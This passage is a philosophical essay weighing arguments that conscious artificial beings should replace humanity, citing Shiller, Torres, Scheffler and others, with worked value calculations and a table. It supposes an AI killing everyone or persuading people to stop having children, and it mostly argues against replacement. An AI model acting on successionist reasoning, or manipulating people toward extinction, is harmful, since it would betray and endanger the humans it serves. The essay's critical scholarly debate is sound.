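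He considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give human lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever limitations improved their lives, and that humans are unlikely to have just the right amount of misery by chance. The second is that people could improve themselves instead. He expects that building artificial beings from scratch would be easier, and adds that even improved humans would need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more diverse, and that people could still keep a token number of humans.

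The last concession weakens the case for extinction. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans whose lives were worth 60 points each, or 20 billion machines whose lives were worth 90. A world of humans would be worth 600 billion points and a world of machines 1,800 billion. If humans kept 1% of the resources and machines used the rest, there would be 100 million humans, and the total would be 1,788 billion. Removing those last humans would add only 12 billion points, or 1% of the gain from full replacement. If the machines could live in space, they might give up even less by leaving humans on Earth.

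### Three views of extinction

Shiller's argument is mainly about the value of what would come after humanity. In 2025, Torres compared three positions on how bad extinction itself would be, distinguishing the process of going extinct from the resulting state of being extinct.

- On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that lead to it.
- On further-loss views, it is also bad that there are no humans afterward, because the world loses things such as future happiness, art and science.
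- On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, perhaps because it would end human suffering or save other species. Most people who hold these views still reject killing.

AI could bring about extinction violently, or it could persuade everyone to stop having children. The three positions lead to different judgments about these cases:

| | AI kills everyone | AI persuades people to stop having children |
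|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if people choose freely and for good reasons |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and worse because no humans come afterward | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but a better state follows | Good |

Torres mostly favors an equivalence view. People who hold such views would be divided over an instant, painless killing, because they disagree about whether death harms the person who dies.

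The table leaves out what the machines' own lives would be like. Happy machines may satisfy someone who regrets the loss of future happiness, but they won't satisfy someone who regrets the loss of human families. Some philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough to include machine descendants. By that definition, humanity would survive even if those machines killed every living person, though the killing would be no less bad for the people who died.

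Even a voluntary extinction could be hard on the last generations. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people would lose interest in much of what they value if they knew humanity was about to end. A cancer researcher might wonder why she should continue her work if nobody would be alive to benefit. Shiller thinks the last humans need not despair. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that human-like successors could make people's lives more meaningful because the successors would live on after people died. This is a reason to create successors, but people could do so and still have children.

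### The case for preserving humanity

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who thinks something matters more when it contributes more to the total value of whatever it is part of. If there is no valuable life elsewhere, life on Earth provides all the value in the universe, and humans probably provide most of it.

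Lavazza and Vilaça therefore want people to preserve humanity. They would create artificial successors only if something like climate change or an incurable virus threatened to end it, so that part of humanity's value would survive. Shiller instead proposes replacing humanity because people could create better successors.

Their argument does not fully answer Shiller, though. They value humans for being conscious and rational, and his artificial beings would be both. Something can have value in itself and still be less valuable than its replacement. To answer him fully, they need a reason to keep something valuable even when something better could replace it.

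Scheffler says that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. A man who loves an old church doesn't want the town to demolish it whenever an architect designs a better one. On this view, people who already value humanity have a reason to preserve it that they don't have for creating a better species. The reason has limits, since the man who loves the church might agree to its demolition if the new building would save many lives.

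### Whether the successors would be conscious

A world of brilliant machines that felt nothing would contain no well-being. By Shiller's standard, it would be worse than a world of humans with reasonably good lives. He assumes in his first premise that people will be able to create consciousness, and he doesn't try to prove it.

As a high-school student, Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked when the person would stop being human. There is no obvious point at which experience would disappear. This is some reason to think that a machine that closely copied a brain could be conscious, but a weaker reason to think so of machines built differently.

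Moravec also asked how anyone could prove that a robot was not conscious if it seemed conscious and said it was. But an AI trained on human writing could describe joy convincingly just because people have described it so often. Shiller relies on similarities to humans in thinking as well as behavior, as people do when they judge that other animals have experiences. He accepts that it is "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether an AI is conscious.

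This doubt greatly affects the calculation. If the machines had only a one in four chance of being conscious, the 1,800 billion points would be worth 450 billion on average, less than the 600 billion from humans. For the machines to be worth more, the chance would have to exceed one in three, or two in three if the same resources could support only 10 billion machines. And if most of the value in the universe comes only from humans, replacing them by mistake would destroy that value permanently. People could avoid that risk by creating some machines and staying alive themselves.

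If the machines were conscious, how people treated them would matter morally. Moravec was content to keep them in "disenfranchised bondage", which would be hard to defend even if their designers had made them enjoy it. Page's wish to let digital minds be free would then seem much more reasonable. But moral standing would not entitle machines to take everyone else's place, just as a newborn's full moral standing does not require her neighbors to move out.

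### Whether better lives justify ending existing ones

Suppose a couple have a moderately happy child and know that another child would be happier if the first were gone. It would be wrong for them to kill the first child, however much happier the other would be. Someone who cared only about total well-being would find this hard to explain, and would also have to approve of killing all 10 billion humans in the earlier example if there were no gentler way to make room for the machines.

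Shiller avoids this conclusion by asking people to help future generations only when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from them. His argument would not support an AI that exterminated humanity to make room for happier machines.

But it is hard to see how humanity would die out if everyone remained free to have children. Suppose 99% of people chose to have none, while the remaining 1%, about 80 million people, and their descendants had three children per couple. After ten generations, there would be about 4.6 billion people. Extinction would require nearly everyone in each generation to choose not to have children, or somebody to force the rest. Without force, Shiller's proposal would more likely lead to a smaller human population living alongside machines.

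### Prejudice or attachment

Page's insult and Shiller's argument both raise the question of whether it is wrong to prefer humans because they are human. Shiller compares attachment to one's own species to bias in favor of one's own sex or race, and asks readers to set that attachment aside.

The comparison to racism is fair in some cases. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to torture it. Someone who ignored its pain because it was made of silicon would be making much the same mistake as a racist who ignores the pain of people of other races.

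Other kinds of partiality are not prejudices. A mother who reads to her own daughter every night does not think other children matter less. Welsh speakers who want their grandchildren to speak Welsh need not believe it is better than Spanish. They would still have good reason to object to letting Welsh die out because Spanish was more efficient. In the same way, people can want humanity to continue without claiming that human lives are the best possible ones.

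Such an attachment justifies keeping a fair share of the world, but probably not all of it. If conscious machines badly needed energy, people could not justify refusing them any just to heat swimming pools. Some people may also come to feel partial toward machines, as Moravec did when he called them children. But that would not require humanity to die out for them, just as parents can love their children and leave them an inheritance without dying early to make room.

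### Why usefulness is irrelevant

Shiller's argument for replacing people depends on the well-being machines would have. People's usefulness could affect only when replacement was practical, and he never says they should be replaced because they are no longer useful. If machines did every job better than people but had no experiences, his argument would give no reason to replace anyone, because resources spent on machines for their own sake would produce no well-being. If machines had wonderful lives but were bad at work, and people still did all the farming and engineering, his argument would favor replacing people as soon as the machines could manage without their help.

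Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that people should replace all animal life on Earth with artificial beings. He bases this on wild animals' desperate and uncertain lives, not on how useful they are.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, considers it totally implausible that ordinary humans would live side by side with "posthumans", as some people hope. Posthumans here means either new machines or people who had turned themselves into digital beings. Torres asks why they would keep humans who were "useless and in the way". This prediction assumes that posthumans would not care about humans for their own sake, but people protect blue whales without needing them for anything. Even if the prediction were correct, it would not show that posthumans were right to get rid of humans.

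AI's successes at mathematics and medical diagnosis suggest that it can do those tasks better than people, but they are hardly evidence that it has a better life, or any life at all. A more capable mind might be able to enjoy more things, but people don't usually think a brilliant surgeon's life is worth more than her patient's. An argument that machines should replace humanity would need evidence about what it is like to be a machine, and machines could make every human worker obsolete without providing that evidence.
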